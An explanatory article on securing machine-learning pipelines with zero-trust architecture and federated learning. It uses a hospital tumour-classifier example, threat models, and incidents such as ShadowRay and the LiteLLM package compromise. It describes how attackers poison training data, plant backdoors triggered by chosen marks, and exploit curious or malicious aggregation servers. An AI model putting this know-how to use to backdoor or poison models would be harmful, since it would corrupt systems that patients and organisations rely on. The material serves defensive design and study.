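# Zero-trust architecture and federated learning as security measures for machine-learning pipelines

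## What zero trust and federated learning are

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which every request for access to data, a program or a machine has to pass its own check, whatever network it comes from. Federated learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on data that stay with many participants, such as hospitals or phones. The participants send model updates instead of their data. Zero trust developed among the security staff of large companies and government departments, and federated learning developed separately at Google. Both can be applied to the machine-learning pipeline, which runs from collecting data through training and storing a model to serving it to users. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI and partner agencies in four countries, recommends zero trust for the environment in which an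 organisation processes its data and federated learning as one of several techniques for preserving privacy.

### The pipeline, stage by stage

A hospital that wants software to flag scans likely to show a tumour might start by exporting scans from its imaging archive, removing the names and asking radiologists to label each image. The images and labels go into a shared store. A training job, a program running on a cluster of graphics processors, reads the store and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often millions, that determine its output) until the model's answers match the labels. The job writes the parameters to a file. Engineers test that file on scans they kept out of training, place it in a registry of approved models and copy it from there to the machine that answers requests from the wards. Radiologists' corrections of the model's mistakes become training data for the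 next version.

An attacker with write access to the store can change labels, and one who controls the training job can read and write everything the job can. Someone can also swap the model file for another between testing and use on the ward. The store deserves particular care because a model learns its decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic, according to the NSA guidance. Bad material in a dataset compromises the model trained on it and any later model built on that one. Although the guidance's stage-by-stage table lists zero-trust infrastructure only under deployment, its general advice is broader. The broader advice is right because the store and the training job need protection at least as much as the finished model.

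### From the perimeter to the single request

The older way to protect such a pipeline is a perimeter, which is a firewall between the organisation's network and the internet, with a login at the entrance. According to *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the reference document on the subject from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a user who has logged in once usually gets access to a broad collection of resources on the internal network. The firewall is good at blocking attackers on the internet, but the perimeter does nothing to hinder lateral movement, in which an attacker who is already inside goes from the first machine to others that hold something more valuable.

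In the hospital's case, a data scientist opens a malicious attachment and an attacker gains control of her laptop. If the scan store and model registry accept requests from any machine on the research network, the attacker does not have to break into either. The perimeter has also become hard to locate because staff work from home, branch offices run their own equipment, and a team that rents processors from a cloud company has part of its pipeline outside the perimeter from the start.

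Zero trust assumes that an attacker has already got in. Rose and colleagues define it as a collection of ideas for minimising uncertainty in enforcing "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that its owner regards as compromised. They concede that no design can eliminate this uncertainty. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the rights its present task needs. A zero trust architecture is an organisation's plan for applying these ideas, including its components, workflows and access rules.

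Two components do the work. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point lets the request through or blocks it. Suppose the hospital's training job asks to read last month's scans:

1. The enforcement point, which sits in front of the store, holds the request and passes it to the decision point.
2. One half of the decision point, the policy engine, weighs the request against the organisation's rules. It considers the identity of the job and of the person who started it, the software versions on the machine, the time, the location and any departure from past behaviour. It grants or denies access and logs the decision.
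3. The other half, the policy administrator, carries the decision out. It issues a credential for this session if one is needed and instructs the enforcement point to open the connection.
4. If circumstances change, for example because someone discovers that the machine is infected, the policy engine can revoke its approval and the administrator closes the connection.

These instructions travel on a separate channel from the scans themselves.

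Behind every enforcement point is an implicit trust zone, an area in which everything is trusted without further checks. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport boarding area, where passengers who have passed through security mix with crew and staff and are not checked again before the gate. A checkpoint cannot apply controls beyond its own location, so moving it closer to what it protects shrinks the zone, although some zone always remains. If the hospital moved its enforcement point from the edge of the research network to the front of the scan store, the zone would shrink from the whole network to the store.

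NIST's document sets out seven tenets, which come down to three ideas.

- **No exemptions.** Every data source and computing service is a resource that needs protection, and all communication gets the same security whether or not it stays on the organisation's own network (tenets 1 and 2).
- **Narrow, temporary access.** The organisation grants access to one resource for one session with the least privilege that will do. It decides by a policy that takes in the current state of the user, program and device, and enforces the decision before any access begins. Permission to read the scans brings no permission to write to the model registry (tenets 3, 4 and 6).
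- **Continuous observation.** The organisation monitors the condition of every device it owns or admits, collects what it can about traffic and requests, and uses the results to improve its rules (tenets 5 and 7).

Rose and colleagues call these an ideal and expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defences. They also warn that the design creates a new risk. Since no two resources can connect without the decision point's approval, an attacker who takes over the policy administrator can open connections that the rules forbid, and an outage there can halt the whole organisation. Even an attacker who can only read the rules learns which accounts are worth stealing.

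Before the term "zero trust" existed, the US Defense Department planned a network called "black core", which would secure individual transactions instead of a boundary. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, began to publicise "de-perimeterisation". John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust". NIST has since followed its definition with a practical guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, for which it worked with 24 collaborators on example systems.

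### One round of federated learning

These measures leave the data in a central store that somebody has to guard. Federated learning removes that store. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a setting in which several parties solve a machine-learning problem under the coordination of a central server while each party's raw data stay where they are. Each party sends only a "focused" update, which contains no more information than the learning task requires, and the server should combine it with others as early as possible.

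*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. One motivating case was the phone keyboard. The text people type on their phones is far better than Wikipedia for learning to predict their next word, but it includes their passwords and private messages.

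Training runs in rounds. The server, which is the party that coordinates the training, selects some participants and sends each of them the current model. Each participant trains its copy on its own data by stochastic gradient descent, the routine method of adjusting parameters in small steps, one batch of examples at a time, in the direction that reduces the error. It then subtracts the model it received from the model it now has. The difference is its update. The server collects the updates and computes:

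new model = old model + learning rate × weighted average of the updates

In symbols, wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η · Σₖ (nₖ/n) · Δₖ. Here wₜ is the model at the start of round t, Δₖ is the update from participant k, nₖ is the number of training examples participant k holds, n is the total across all participants in the round, and η is the server's learning rate.

For example, suppose one model parameter starts at 0.50 and three hospitals take part. The largest has 6,000 scans and ends its local training with the value 0.60, an update of +0.10. The next has 3,000 scans and ends at 0.45, an update of −0.05. The smallest has 1,000 scans and ends at 0.30, an update of −0.20. The average update, weighted by number of scans, is 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.025. With a learning rate of 1, the next round starts from the new value of 0.525.

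McMahan and colleagues wrote the step differently, as a weighted average of the participants' models. The result is the same when the learning rate is 1, and *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) notes this equivalence for the original algorithm. A separate learning rate for the server was added later. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020) gives the theory for it. The server can treat the average update as if it were a gradient and pass it to any of several standard optimisers. *FDA-Opt* (2025) still describes plain averaging as the most widely used algorithm.

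Averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't generally work well. When McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models from different random starting points and averaged them, the resulting model performed badly. When both models started from the same point and trained on different data, the average had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either model alone. This is why the server starts every round of federated learning by sending everyone the same model.

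Letting participants train for a while before they report also saves communication, which is the scarce resource on phones. McMahan and colleagues compared their federated averaging algorithm with a baseline in which each participant computes only one gradient per round. In a next-word prediction test, they used 10 million public posts from a social network, grouped by author into more than 500,000 simulated participants, with 200 taking part in each round. Federated averaging reached an accuracy of 10.5 per cent in 35 rounds, compared with 820 for the baseline.

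The number of rounds saved depends on how the data are distributed among participants. Participants' data usually differ in systematic ways, and such data are called heterogeneous or "non-IID". With handwritten digits shuffled evenly among 100 participants, the best setting cut the rounds needed from 626 to 18. When most participants held only two of the ten digits, the best setting cut them from 483 to 173, and three of the eight settings were slower than the baseline. Yet training on Shakespeare sped up far more when each participant held the lines of one speaking role than when the lines were shuffled evenly. The researchers suspect that a few roles had so many lines that long local training became more useful. Heterogeneity therefore does not always hurt accuracy, but it is a persistent problem for security because honest participants will send updates that look quite different.

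### Ten hospitals and a million phones

Federated learning among a few organisations is usually called cross-silo. An example would be ten hospitals training a classifier for scans together, with a research institute running the server. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, put the usual limit for such projects at about a hundred participants. In cross-device federated learning, the participants are very many personal devices. For example, a company that makes a phone keyboard might train a next-word model on a million phones. The typical characteristics below come from Avent and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues.

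| | Cross-silo (the hospitals) | Cross-device (the phones) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
| Taking part in one round | usually all of them | 50 to 5,000 |
| Availability | almost always online | only when idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi; 5 per cent or more drop out during a round |
| Identity | the server can address each one by name | no identifiers |
| Participation over time | the same participants return every round | most devices take part once |

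The last two rows matter most for security. The research institute has a contract with each of its ten hospitals, knows their names and keeps a record of everything each has sent, while the keyboard company has none of this for its phones. Avent and colleagues give 500 to 10,000 rounds as the normal length of a training run. If 1,000 phones take part in each round, a million phones are enough for 1,000 rounds without any phone returning, so every update can come from a phone with no history.

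Zero trust also fits the hospitals better than the keyboard company. Rose and colleagues intend their tenets for work inside an organisation or between partner organisations. They exclude services open to the anonymous public, because a company cannot impose its internal rules on its customers. They allow an exception for outsiders with a special relationship, such as registered customers. The keyboard company might use that exception, but it still does not own or manage any of the phones.

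Cross-device systems came into wide use first. Google uses federated learning in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple in its QuickType keyboard and in the voice recognition behind "Hey Siri". Wang and colleagues list cross-silo projects in drug discovery, financial fraud detection and predicting the oxygen needs of COVID-19 patients. But when NIST and the British government introduced their joint article series in *The UK-US Blog Series on Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, they knew of only a limited number of cases in which separate organisations had used the method to collaborate.

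### Authorised and honest

A project can use both architectures. The institute could put its server behind an enforcement point, so that each hospital would have to prove its identity and the condition of its machine before submitting an update. Those checks would establish who sent the update and whether the sender was allowed to, but the update could still have been computed from mislabelled scans or without any scans.

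Access control has this limit everywhere. Rose and colleagues describe an attacker who holds the credentials and company computer of a human resources employee. A well-built zero trust architecture should keep that attacker away from everything outside the employee's normal duties, but the attacker may still be able to read the employee database, because the employee can. Evidence of origin has the same limit. The NSA guidance recommends cryptographically secured metadata that record where a file came from and who edited it, but cautions that such metadata do not show whether the content is true.

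Suppose an export script at one of the ten hospitals has mixed up two diagnostic labels. The hospital's certificate is valid, its machine has every security patch, and its update arrives on schedule and in the right format. The session satisfies all seven tenets but delivers a harmful update. If someone at the hospital had mixed up the labels on purpose, a simple form of poisoning, the update could be identical. Monitoring for unusual behaviour helps against stolen credentials but has little to detect here, because the access pattern is normal. A check of the machine's condition might expose an intruder's software, but not a staff member who mislabels scans by hand.

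In a pipeline with a central store, an engineer who suspects a problem can inspect the scans. Federated learning prevents this because it is designed to keep the data off the central server. According to NIST's *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, the organisation that trains the model cannot assess the quality of the training data, or even check whether they have the right format. *CADRE* (2025), a paper on checking whether data are ready for federated training, adds that ordinary work such as cleaning data and choosing features becomes difficult when data scientists cannot look across sites. The NIST article also notes that there is often no observable difference between a malicious participant and an honest one with poor data.

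Early tests of federated learning mostly did not address this problem. McMahan and colleagues listed participants who send corrupted updates among the practical issues outside the scope of their study. In the American and British governments' prize challenges for privacy-preserving federated learning, the organisers supplied clean, unpoisoned data in an agreed format and distributed it evenly among the participants. The results show that the training works when participants are honest and their data is tidy.

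The server still receives the updates unless the system hides them, and researchers have sometimes recovered information about the training data from them. McMahan and colleagues wrote that participants must still place some trust in the server. The server must also trust the participants. In zero-trust terms, the averaging step is an implicit trust zone, because once an update has passed the enforcement point, its weight depends only on the number of examples behind it, which the participant reports.

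## Deciding which attackers to defend against

A threat model is a written statement of which attackers a system should withstand and which it need not. A project needs one before it chooses its defences, because each defence stops only some attackers. Stricter logins, for example, don't stop a participating hospital from mislabelling its own scans, and hiding model updates from the server doesn't protect against a stolen laptop.

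*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which NIST publishes as AI 100-2 E2025, classifies attacks by the stage of the pipeline, the attacker's goal, the capabilities required and the attacker's knowledge of the system. It covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leaves conventional break-ins to older cybersecurity taxonomies. A team that works from AI 100-2 alone will therefore overlook threats such as the use of an administrator's password to steal the model file.

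### Goals and capabilities

Someone attacking the hospitals' project might want to steal the patients' scans or the finished model. A saboteur might want to make the model less accurate for everybody or halt the project. The most selective goal is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. A classifier with a backdoor might report "no tumour" whenever a scan has a small mark in one corner, and work normally otherwise.

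Vassilev and colleagues group these five goals into three classes. Privacy compromises include theft of data and theft of the model, availability breakdown includes disruption and general loss of accuracy, and integrity violations include backdoors. For generative models they add a fourth class, misuse, in which a user bypasses the owner's restrictions on what the model may produce, but this class hardly matters for a tumour classifier.

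Early on, the keyboard company can more or less give up on preventing theft of its model, because it sends the model to every phone. Kairouz and colleagues point out in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that someone who fully controls a phone can inspect the model on it. The hospitals can still hope to keep their model among ten organisations.

For each remaining goal, the team has to work out which capabilities an attacker would need. The taxonomy lists six: control over the training data, their labels, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs to the finished model, plus the ability to send it queries. A backdoor attack that uses poisoned examples requires two of these, because the attacker must get marked scans into the training set and later get the mark onto a real patient's scan. A stranger who manages the first may be unable to do the second, but a technician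 in the imaging department could do both. Someone who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor, which is a particular risk when a project outsources its training.

The choice also depends on how much an attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can only use the model as others do. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between grey-box. Every participant in federated learning has grey-box knowledge, because the server sends out the model in each round and only the other participants' data stay hidden. The hospitals would do well to assume that an attacker also knows their defences, since ten IT departments will have seen the design.

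### Eight positions

The team can assign goals and capabilities more easily once it knows what position an attacker might occupy. The table lists eight positions and shows which architecture addresses each in principle.

| Position | What the attacker starts with | Zero trust | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | no account and no role in the project | yes | no |
| Thief of a valid credential | the login of an employee or a program | yes | no |
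| Insider | legitimate rights to part of the pipeline | yes | no |
| Supplier of data or models | files that the project takes in | no | no |
| User of the deployed model | permission to send queries | no | no |
| Compromised participant | a permitted place in the training | no | no |
| Curious server | the participants' messages; follows the protocol | no | yes |
| Malicious server | the participants' messages; departs from the protocol | no | no |

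A "yes" means that the architecture is designed with this attacker in mind, though the protection is weaker in some rows than in others. Zero trust limits a credential thief or an insider to what the account is allowed to reach. Rose and colleagues expect attackers to respond by targeting the accounts that can reach what they want. They recommend multi-factor login for people but warn that a software agent that administers the network may have to present only a single key, so the list of accounts worth stealing should include those used by programs. Kairouz and colleagues count as insiders the engineers and analysts who never touch the server but see the models from several training runs.

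Federated learning gets its only "yes" because the scans never reach the server, although the updates may still reveal some of what the scans contain. It gets a "no" against outsiders because each hospital still has an imaging archive to protect.

Half the rows in the table contain no "yes". The supplier, the user and the compromised participant act through a channel the project has opened for them, and a malicious server runs the training itself. Defending against each of these four attackers requires a further measure beyond the two architectures.

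Suppliers are easy to overlook as attackers because they may never log in to anything. Developers of large generative models often collect training data from lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy some of the domains on such a list and replace their content. An attacker can also offer a ready-made model with a backdoor, and researchers have found backdoors that survive when the organisation that downloads the model trains it further.

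Users can become suppliers of data. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world, because it takes some control over the training, but they list three documented cases:

- In 2016 Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay after less than 24 hours, because users had poisoned it through conversation.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail in an attempt to teach its spam filter to let malicious messages through.
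- Someone submitted altered samples of a family of ransomware through a popular virus-sharing platform, which caused the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family.

In all three cases, the owner kept updating the model with what people submitted, and none involved federated learning. The hospital from the first example has a similar weakness because radiologists' corrections go into the next version of its model, but far fewer people can exploit it.

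### Curious and malicious servers

According to *Simple Yet Effective* (2025), a paper on extracting private data from language models that several parties train together, researchers usually make two assumptions about an attacker's access to federated training: whether the attacker is a participant or the server, and whether it follows the protocol or breaks it.

Kairouz and colleagues define a server attacker as anyone with full administrative control of the machine, whether they are authorized to have it or gained it by breaking in. Even if the hospitals have every reason to trust the research institute, an intruder could take over the server. A curious server, which many papers call "honest-but-curious" or "semi-honest", can inspect every message it receives but does not interfere with the training. A malicious server can inspect messages and also interfere with the training.

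Definitions of a semi-honest, or curious, attacker differ on what the attacker sees. *Threats to Federated Learning*, a 2020 survey, assumes that passive attackers observe only the averaged gradient, while Kairouz and colleagues assume that a curious server sees each participant's update separately. Designers could truthfully describe a system as secure against semi-honest attackers if it is safe against the first kind, even if it leaks patient data to the second.

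Malicious servers vary just as much. *No More Guessing* (2026) presents an attack that reconstructs training data from participants' updates. The server alters the parameters of the model it sends out, and the participants load them without checking. It cannot change the model's structure, such as by adding layers, and it knows nothing about the data except the range of each input. Several earlier attacks required the server to change the structure or know more about the data, so this attacker is more plausible. But the participants in the paper compute a single gradient on all their data at once. Under federated averaging, they would take many local steps before sending an update, so the result may not carry over. A threat model should therefore specify the training algorithm too.

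*Federated learning with differential privacy and an untrusted aggregator* (2023) takes an intermediate assumption from an earlier system, Orchard, that the server is curious most of the time and occasionally malicious. This fits the institute rather well, because contracts and audits give its staff good reason to follow the protocol, but one rogue administrator could depart from it for a week. The hospitals should assume at least a curious server, because the institute routinely receives their updates and they have no way to notice if someone there studies them.

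### How often a compromised participant takes part

The danger from compromised participants depends partly on how many of them are in a round. Suppose an attacker controls 0.1 per cent of the keyboard company's million phones, which is 1,000 phones, and the server draws 1,000 phones at random for each round. On average, one of those drawn belongs to the attacker. If f is the compromised share and m the number of phones drawn, the chance of at least one is

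1 − (1 − f)ᵐ = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

If the attacker controls 0.01 per cent of the phones, or 100, the chance that at least one of them takes part in a given round falls to 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent. But a normal training run has at least 500 rounds, and the chance that the attacker has taken part at least once reaches 95 per cent after 30.

An attacker who compromises one of ten hospitals controls 10 per cent of the participants, and that hospital takes part in every round. To control the same share of a million phones, the attacker would need to compromise 100,000 of them. If all participants report equal amounts of data, the hospital also contributes a tenth of each update, whereas a single phone in a round of 1,000 contributes a thousandth.

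Regular participation matters because some attacks depend on it. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), another survey, separates one-shot attacks, which can succeed in a single round, from continuous ones, which need repeated participation. According to Vassilev and colleagues, most backdoors fade from the shared model if the compromised participants do not return regularly, and attacks on general accuracy usually require control of a large percentage of participants. An attacker with 100 phones that each report once would struggle to meet either requirement, but a compromised hospital can easily participate regularly.

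Many poisoning experiments place a fixed number of malicious participants in every round. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) criticises this assumption, using the example of a server that draws 10 of 100 participants at random each round. By the paper's calculation, an attacker would have to compromise 71 of the 100 to have a 99 per cent chance of at least four malicious participants in a round (69 if the server never draws the same participant twice in a round). The chance that any particular participant is in all of five given rounds is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The criticism holds for phones, which are the paper's subject, but a fixed number of malicious participants is the correct assumption for ten hospitals that all take part in every round.

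The shares of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent are illustrative, and researchers disagree about which shares are realistic. *Federated learning with differential privacy and an untrusted aggregator* justifies a small share by arguing that nobody is likely to control more than a small percentage of billions of devices. That is reasonable if attackers must break into phones one by one, but a malicious update to a popular app could compromise large numbers of phones at once, and an attacker who can register fake phones doesn't need to break into any. The argument also doesn't apply to the hospitals, where one compromised hospital is already a tenth of the participants.

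### Putting the assumptions in writing

Kairouz and colleagues show how exact a threat model can be. In their example, the attacker can observe everything on the server but cannot influence it, and at the same time has full control of up to a fraction γ of the participants. The example combines two positions, since a curious server may well have an accomplice among the participants. They also want the protection to weaken gradually, instead of collapsing, when an attacker exceeds the stated limits. For the ten hospitals, a first version might be:

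We assume that the server follows the protocol, so we do not defend against one that alters the model before sending it out. The server's administrators may still read every update. We also assume that at most one hospital is compromised. It may send any update in any round and share what it knows with the administrators. An outsider may hold one valid login at any site. We do not trust the supplier of the starting model.

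The last sentence is the most useful one to argue about because it describes the risk the hospitals are accepting. If they decide that an intruder might take over the institute's server, they will have to delete that sentence and pay for stronger protection.

Specialists find threat models hard to specify. In NIST's August 2024 article *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, four winners of the British and American prize challenges describe the difficulties. Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool explain that researchers use several different threat models even for a familiar attack such as poisoning. No existing formal model can express all the different assumptions, so defences are hard to compare. The competing definitions of a curious attacker are an example of this problem. Huang and Dong also mention an easily overlooked attacker, a participant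 who contributes nothing but takes the finished model.

The article adds that it is often very difficult to say with confidence whether real attackers will be curious, malicious or something in between. It recommends starting with the most serious risks of the particular deployment, then checking that the threat model includes every capability an attacker would need to cause them. Designers may otherwise be tempted to assume weaker attackers, who are generally easier to defend against.

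Mat Weldon of the UK Office for National Statistics sees a further problem, which is that every federated system is built to order. Each has many parts that need their own security tests, so designing a new system is easier than "red teaming" it (attacking it to find its weaknesses). He expects standard protocols to emerge within a few years, as they did for commerce on the web. Michael Fenton of the company Trūata reports that most of the systems his team has seen contained small but critical design flaws that could lead to privacy breaches, typically because the designers had added privacy protection to an existing system to save time and money. These are the impressions of a few practitioners, and the article gives no count. Still, a hospital that connects federated training to its existing imaging archive is doing what Fenton describes, and its threat model should cover the archive and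 the export script as well as the new software.

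## Restricting access to training data, code and machines

Zero trust addresses three of the eight attackers in the threat model: the outsider, the person using a stolen credential, and the insider. To apply it to model training, a hospital first lists what it owns and gives every job an identity. It then writes rules for each stage, adds access checks where the rules apply, issues credentials that expire quickly, and reviews the logs. The ten hospitals in the federated project need these controls as much as a hospital that trains alone, because each still keeps its own scans and runs its own training jobs.

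### Setting up the controls

Rose and colleagues say an organisation should make an inventory of its equipment, users, programs and working processes before it changes any access rules. The policy engine refuses requests that it has too little information to evaluate, so a resource missing from the inventory is usually discovered when somebody's work stops. The hospital's inventory has six main entries: the scan store, the labels, the training code, the computing cluster, the model registry and the server that runs the model for the wards. It also needs to include resources nobody manages, such as a server that a researcher set up for one project and left running. Rose and colleagues suggest converting a low-risk process first, which here could be a research model that no ward uses.

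Next, every job needs its own identity. Training jobs often read their data with a password that is stored in a configuration file and shared with several other jobs. The log then shows that the password opened the store, but not which job used it. A workload identity is a short-lived, verifiable credential for one program. The cluster's scheduler, which starts the job, has a record of who submitted it and which version of the code it runs. The scheduler confirms these facts to an identity service, which signs a statement containing them and an expiry time. The scan store can check the signature without holding a password for the job. Attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about the machine's software, can strengthen the statement.

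Rose and colleagues advise organisations to assign rights individually instead of giving them to everyone in a role. A job for the tumour model should therefore not receive whatever "training jobs" in general may do. The third step is to write down what each stage needs and refuse everything else:

| Stage | Who or what asks | What the policy allows |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | export script | add new scans |
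| Labelling | radiologist | write labels for assigned scans |
| Training | training job | read one version of the scans and labels, save one candidate model |
| Testing | test job | read the candidate model and the held-out scans, save the results |
| Release | release program | copy a model to the wards after two engineers have approved it |

The policy engine can apply such rules in two ways. Under a criteria-based policy, a request must meet every condition. Under a score-based policy, the engine adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold for the resource. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for the condition of the device, 0.3 for usual behaviour and 0.2 for location. A data scientist with a fully patched laptop (1), working at an odd hour (0.5) from home (0.5), scores 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.75. If the training code requires 0.6 and the scans 0.8, she can read the code but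 must pass another login check to see the scans. Fixed criteria suit training jobs better, because the hospital knows in advance what a job needs, while scores suit people whose habits vary. Rose and colleagues expect either method to need a period of tuning, during which the engine refuses some legitimate requests.

The fourth step is to place enforcement points in front of the scan store, the cluster and the model registry, and on the route out to the internet. Each resource should be reachable only through its enforcement point, and an outsider who probes the network may not even discover that the resource exists. A single gateway in front of everything would be cheaper but may not protect each resource individually. Rose and colleagues describe that arrangement as useful for old systems that can't work with a gateway of their own. The outbound enforcement point is easy to forget because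 the other three control what comes in. A job that has read the scans can send them anywhere unless something limits its destinations, and most training jobs need very few.

Credentials should last only as long as the task requires. If the hospital used to change its shared password every 90 days, switching to credentials that expire after an hour cuts the longest time a thief could use a stolen one from 90 days to one hour. Short lifetimes help most when the thief doesn't use the credential right away. They help less against malicious software inside the job, which can use the credential at once and its replacements for as long as the job runs.

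Finally, the hospital logs each request with the requester's identity, the decision and the reason. It should regularly review these logs to find refused requests that suggest an attack or a badly written rule, and access rights that nobody has used in months, which it can withdraw.

### One training job

A data scientist submits a training job at nine in the evening, and it runs until four in the morning.

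1. She logs in with a second factor. The enforcement point at the cluster checks her identity, the condition of her laptop and whether a colleague has reviewed the code. The job then starts under its own identity and does not inherit her rights.
2. The job asks the hospital's internal package store for the software libraries it needs. The policy engine allows it to read them.
3. The job asks to read version 14 of the scans and labels. It receives a credential for that version, valid for one hour, and renews it while it runs. If the machine fails a health check, the next renewal fails.
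4. Through a programming error, the job tries to write a changed label back to the store. The enforcement point refuses, because the job may only read.
5. One of the libraries tries to send usage statistics to its maker. The outbound checkpoint blocks the connection and logs it. An attempt to steal scans could produce the same log entry, so somebody has to find out which it was.
6. The job saves its model in the registry as a candidate. It cannot mark the model as approved or overwrite an older one.
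7. The job ends, the policy administrator closes its sessions, and the last credential expires within the hour.

These checks leave one large gap at the first step, the code review. If the reviewer misses a malicious change in the training code, the job can make only permitted requests and still produce a model with a backdoor. Investigators can later use the job's identity to find out which code ran.

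### A stolen labelling account

Suppose an attacker tricks a radiologist into revealing her login for the labelling software. On a flat network, where any logged-in account can use everything, the attacker can read and write all six main resources. For the cluster, "write" means starting jobs.

| Resource | Flat network | Least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Scan store | read, write | none |
| Labels | read, write | write |
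| Training code | read, write | none |
| Computing cluster | read, write | none |
| Model registry | read, write | none |
| Server for the wards | read, write | none |
| **Rights in total** | **12** | **1** |

Least privilege removes eleven of the twelve rights, so the attacker can no longer copy the whole archive, replace the model or run programs on the cluster. The labelling software fetches each assigned scan under its own identity and displays it, so the radiologist needs no right to the scan store, although the attacker will still see the assigned scans.

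The remaining right is enough to mislabel training data. If the radiologist labels 100 scans a day, an attacker who works at her pace can write 2,000 labels in twenty working days. By reversing one in ten, the attacker would put 200 wrong labels into the training set, and every request would comply with the policy. The number of rights is therefore a poor measure of the danger, because the last one gives access to the labels the model is trained on.

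Rose and colleagues recommend judging each request against the account's history. In their example, a personnel officer normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. A policy engine that considers each request separately may miss a sudden jump to more than 100, while one that also uses records of past behaviour can raise an alarm. The same method would catch an attacker who wrote 500 labels in one night, but not one who kept to the radiologist's normal pace.

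A second reading of the scans can catch the wrong labels. If another radiologist independently labels a random 5 per cent of the scans, the sample will include ten of the 200 wrong labels on average, and the chance that it includes none is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 30,000. But honest radiologists also disagree about scans, so the hospital has to know how often they normally do before it can tell whether ten conflicts are suspicious. Once the hospital knows about the theft, it can use the log to find every label the account wrote since the date of the theft and have those scans read again.

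### When everything inside is trusted

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI workloads across a cluster of machines. It ran jobs for anyone who could reach it, without requiring a login. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes two attack campaigns against Ray clusters whose owners had left them open to the internet. Lumelsky and Elbaz's employer, the security company Oligo, disclosed the first in March 2024. Attackers used the clusters to generate cryptocurrency and stole passwords and data from running AI workloads.

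Ray's developers dispute that this is a flaw. They designed the software for a strictly controlled network and advise that "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster". In zero-trust terms, the whole cluster is an implicit trust zone and its owner has to supply the enforcement point, which many owners did not do. Oligo counted a few thousand exposed servers during its first investigation and more than 230,000 by November 2025, but it confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised, and others were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers. Oligo has a commercial interest because it sells protection for such systems, but the basic weakness is not in doubt, since Ray's developers describe the same behaviour as intended.

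A different group ran the second campaign, which Oligo discovered in November 2025 but which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers used Ray's own scheduling functions to run their software on every machine in a cluster. They used only about 60 per cent of the processors to avoid attention. On some clusters they used the graphics processors heavily while Ray's dashboard showed no use.

An enforcement point in front of each cluster would have blocked these outsiders, and a short list of permitted destinations would have hindered the data theft and the mining. The false dashboard reading is a reason to collect monitoring data from outside the system being monitored. These measures would not protect the machines in a cluster from each other. An attacker who got in through a legitimate job could still use the scheduler to reach the rest, so the hospital should not run its patient data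 and an untested research project on the same cluster.

A second case shows the same mistake in a software release. LiteLLM is a Python package that connects programs to language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), from which developers install such packages. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the attackers had obtained a publishing token through Trivy, a security scanner they had compromised earlier. During installation, the malicious versions searched each computer for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers. Attackers can use stolen keys of this kind to compromise other packages.

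Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, reports that LiteLLM's release pipeline gave the Trivy scanner and other tools access to all its secrets, including the PyPI token. The scanner had to read LiteLLM's code but did not need permission to publish new versions, and under least privilege it would not have had that permission. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments and safer separation of the release step. The project has also replaced its long-lived token, which a thief could keep using for months if the break-in went unnoticed, with PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which issues short-lived tokens to a recognised release process.

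Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give about 40 minutes. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is better for planning because PyPI runs the index and also reports when the first warning came in, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 in 2 hours and 32 minutes. The malicious downloads were about 46 per cent of that total, and PyPI concludes that 40 to 50 per cent of installations take the newest version available.

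A training job that installs the newest version of every package therefore relies on whoever published those versions, even if they did so a minute ago. PyPI recommends fixing the exact versions and their checksums, and waiting a few days before installing new releases. A three-day wait would have avoided this attack, but it would also delay urgent security fixes. That delay matters more now that AI models have cut the time between a vulnerability and its exploitation from months to hours, according to Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026). PyPI advises pairing the wait with a vulnerability scanner so that security updates can skip the wait. That exception is sensible, but the hospital should decide who may use it, since an attacker could present a malicious release as an urgent fix.

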